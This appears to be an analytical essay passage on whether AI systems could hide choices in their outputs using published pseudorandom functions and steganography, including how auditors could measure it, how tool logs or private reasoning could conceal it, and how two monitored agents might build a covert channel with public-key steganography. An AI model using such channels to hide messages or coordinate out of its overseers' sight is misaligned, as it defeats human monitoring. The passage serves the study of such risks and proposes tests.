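A sufficiently capable optimizer wouldn't need gradient descent to discover a pseudorandom function, because it could use a published one. An AI system that can write and run code can call secure pseudorandom functions, which are short programs in standard software libraries. If such a system had a reason to hide its choices and knew that someone was comparing its outputs with a base distribution, it could use published steganography schemes that trained detectors can barely detect.

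A model that has the method still doesn't control the sampler, because a language model normally supplies only probabilities and a separate program draws the tokens. Suppose the original model gives two words a probability of one half each. If the new model leaves those probabilities alone, the sampler picks between the words at random and no selection occurs. To follow a secret rule, the new model has to raise the probability of the preferred word to nearly one, which adds about one bit to the log ratio between the two models' probabilities for the text. After 500 such choices, anyone who can run both models on the same text would measure about 500 bits.

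A system with tools can avoid this by writing a program that drafts many replies and keeps one according to a key. The program then appears in the system's logs, and the key may too. The system could also make the selection in private reasoning, if the auditor can't read it. Both methods depend on what the overseers record, because the cryptography hides the selection only from people who see just the outputs.

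The strongest reason to doubt that optimization will often produce hidden selection is that an optimizer rewarded by scores computed without the key gains almost nothing from it. Selection that no efficient test can detect leaves those scores almost unchanged. The optimizer gains only if a reader with the key, such as another copy of the system or a later session of the same one, acts on what it reads.

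Someone who expects deliberate hiding can answer that such readers may become common. Two AI agents that share a reward and work under a monitor are in a similar position to CycleGAN's two networks. If the monitor penalizes open coordination and the agents do better when they coordinate, training rewards a private channel. A capable pair might then choose a secure code rather than a crude one like CycleGAN's. They would still have to agree on a key without the monitor detecting it, but with public-key steganography the sender only needs to learn the receiver's public key.

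Researchers have begun to measure how well current models can deliberately hide information in text, but a poor result for one model is weak evidence about its successors. Also, a model that can use a code when instructed may never do so unprompted.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether capable systems will have both a motive to hide selection and a reader for it. A single well-documented case would show that hidden selection can arise without being built in, such as logs of a system using a keyed function to choose its outputs when nobody had told it to hide anything. Evidence against it is harder to collect. Researchers could give the most capable agents a shared reward, a monitor that penalizes open coordination, and access to encryption software. If the agents repeatedly failed to build a secret channel even though they could do so when asked, deliberate hiding would look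 less likely, at least for systems trained in the same way.
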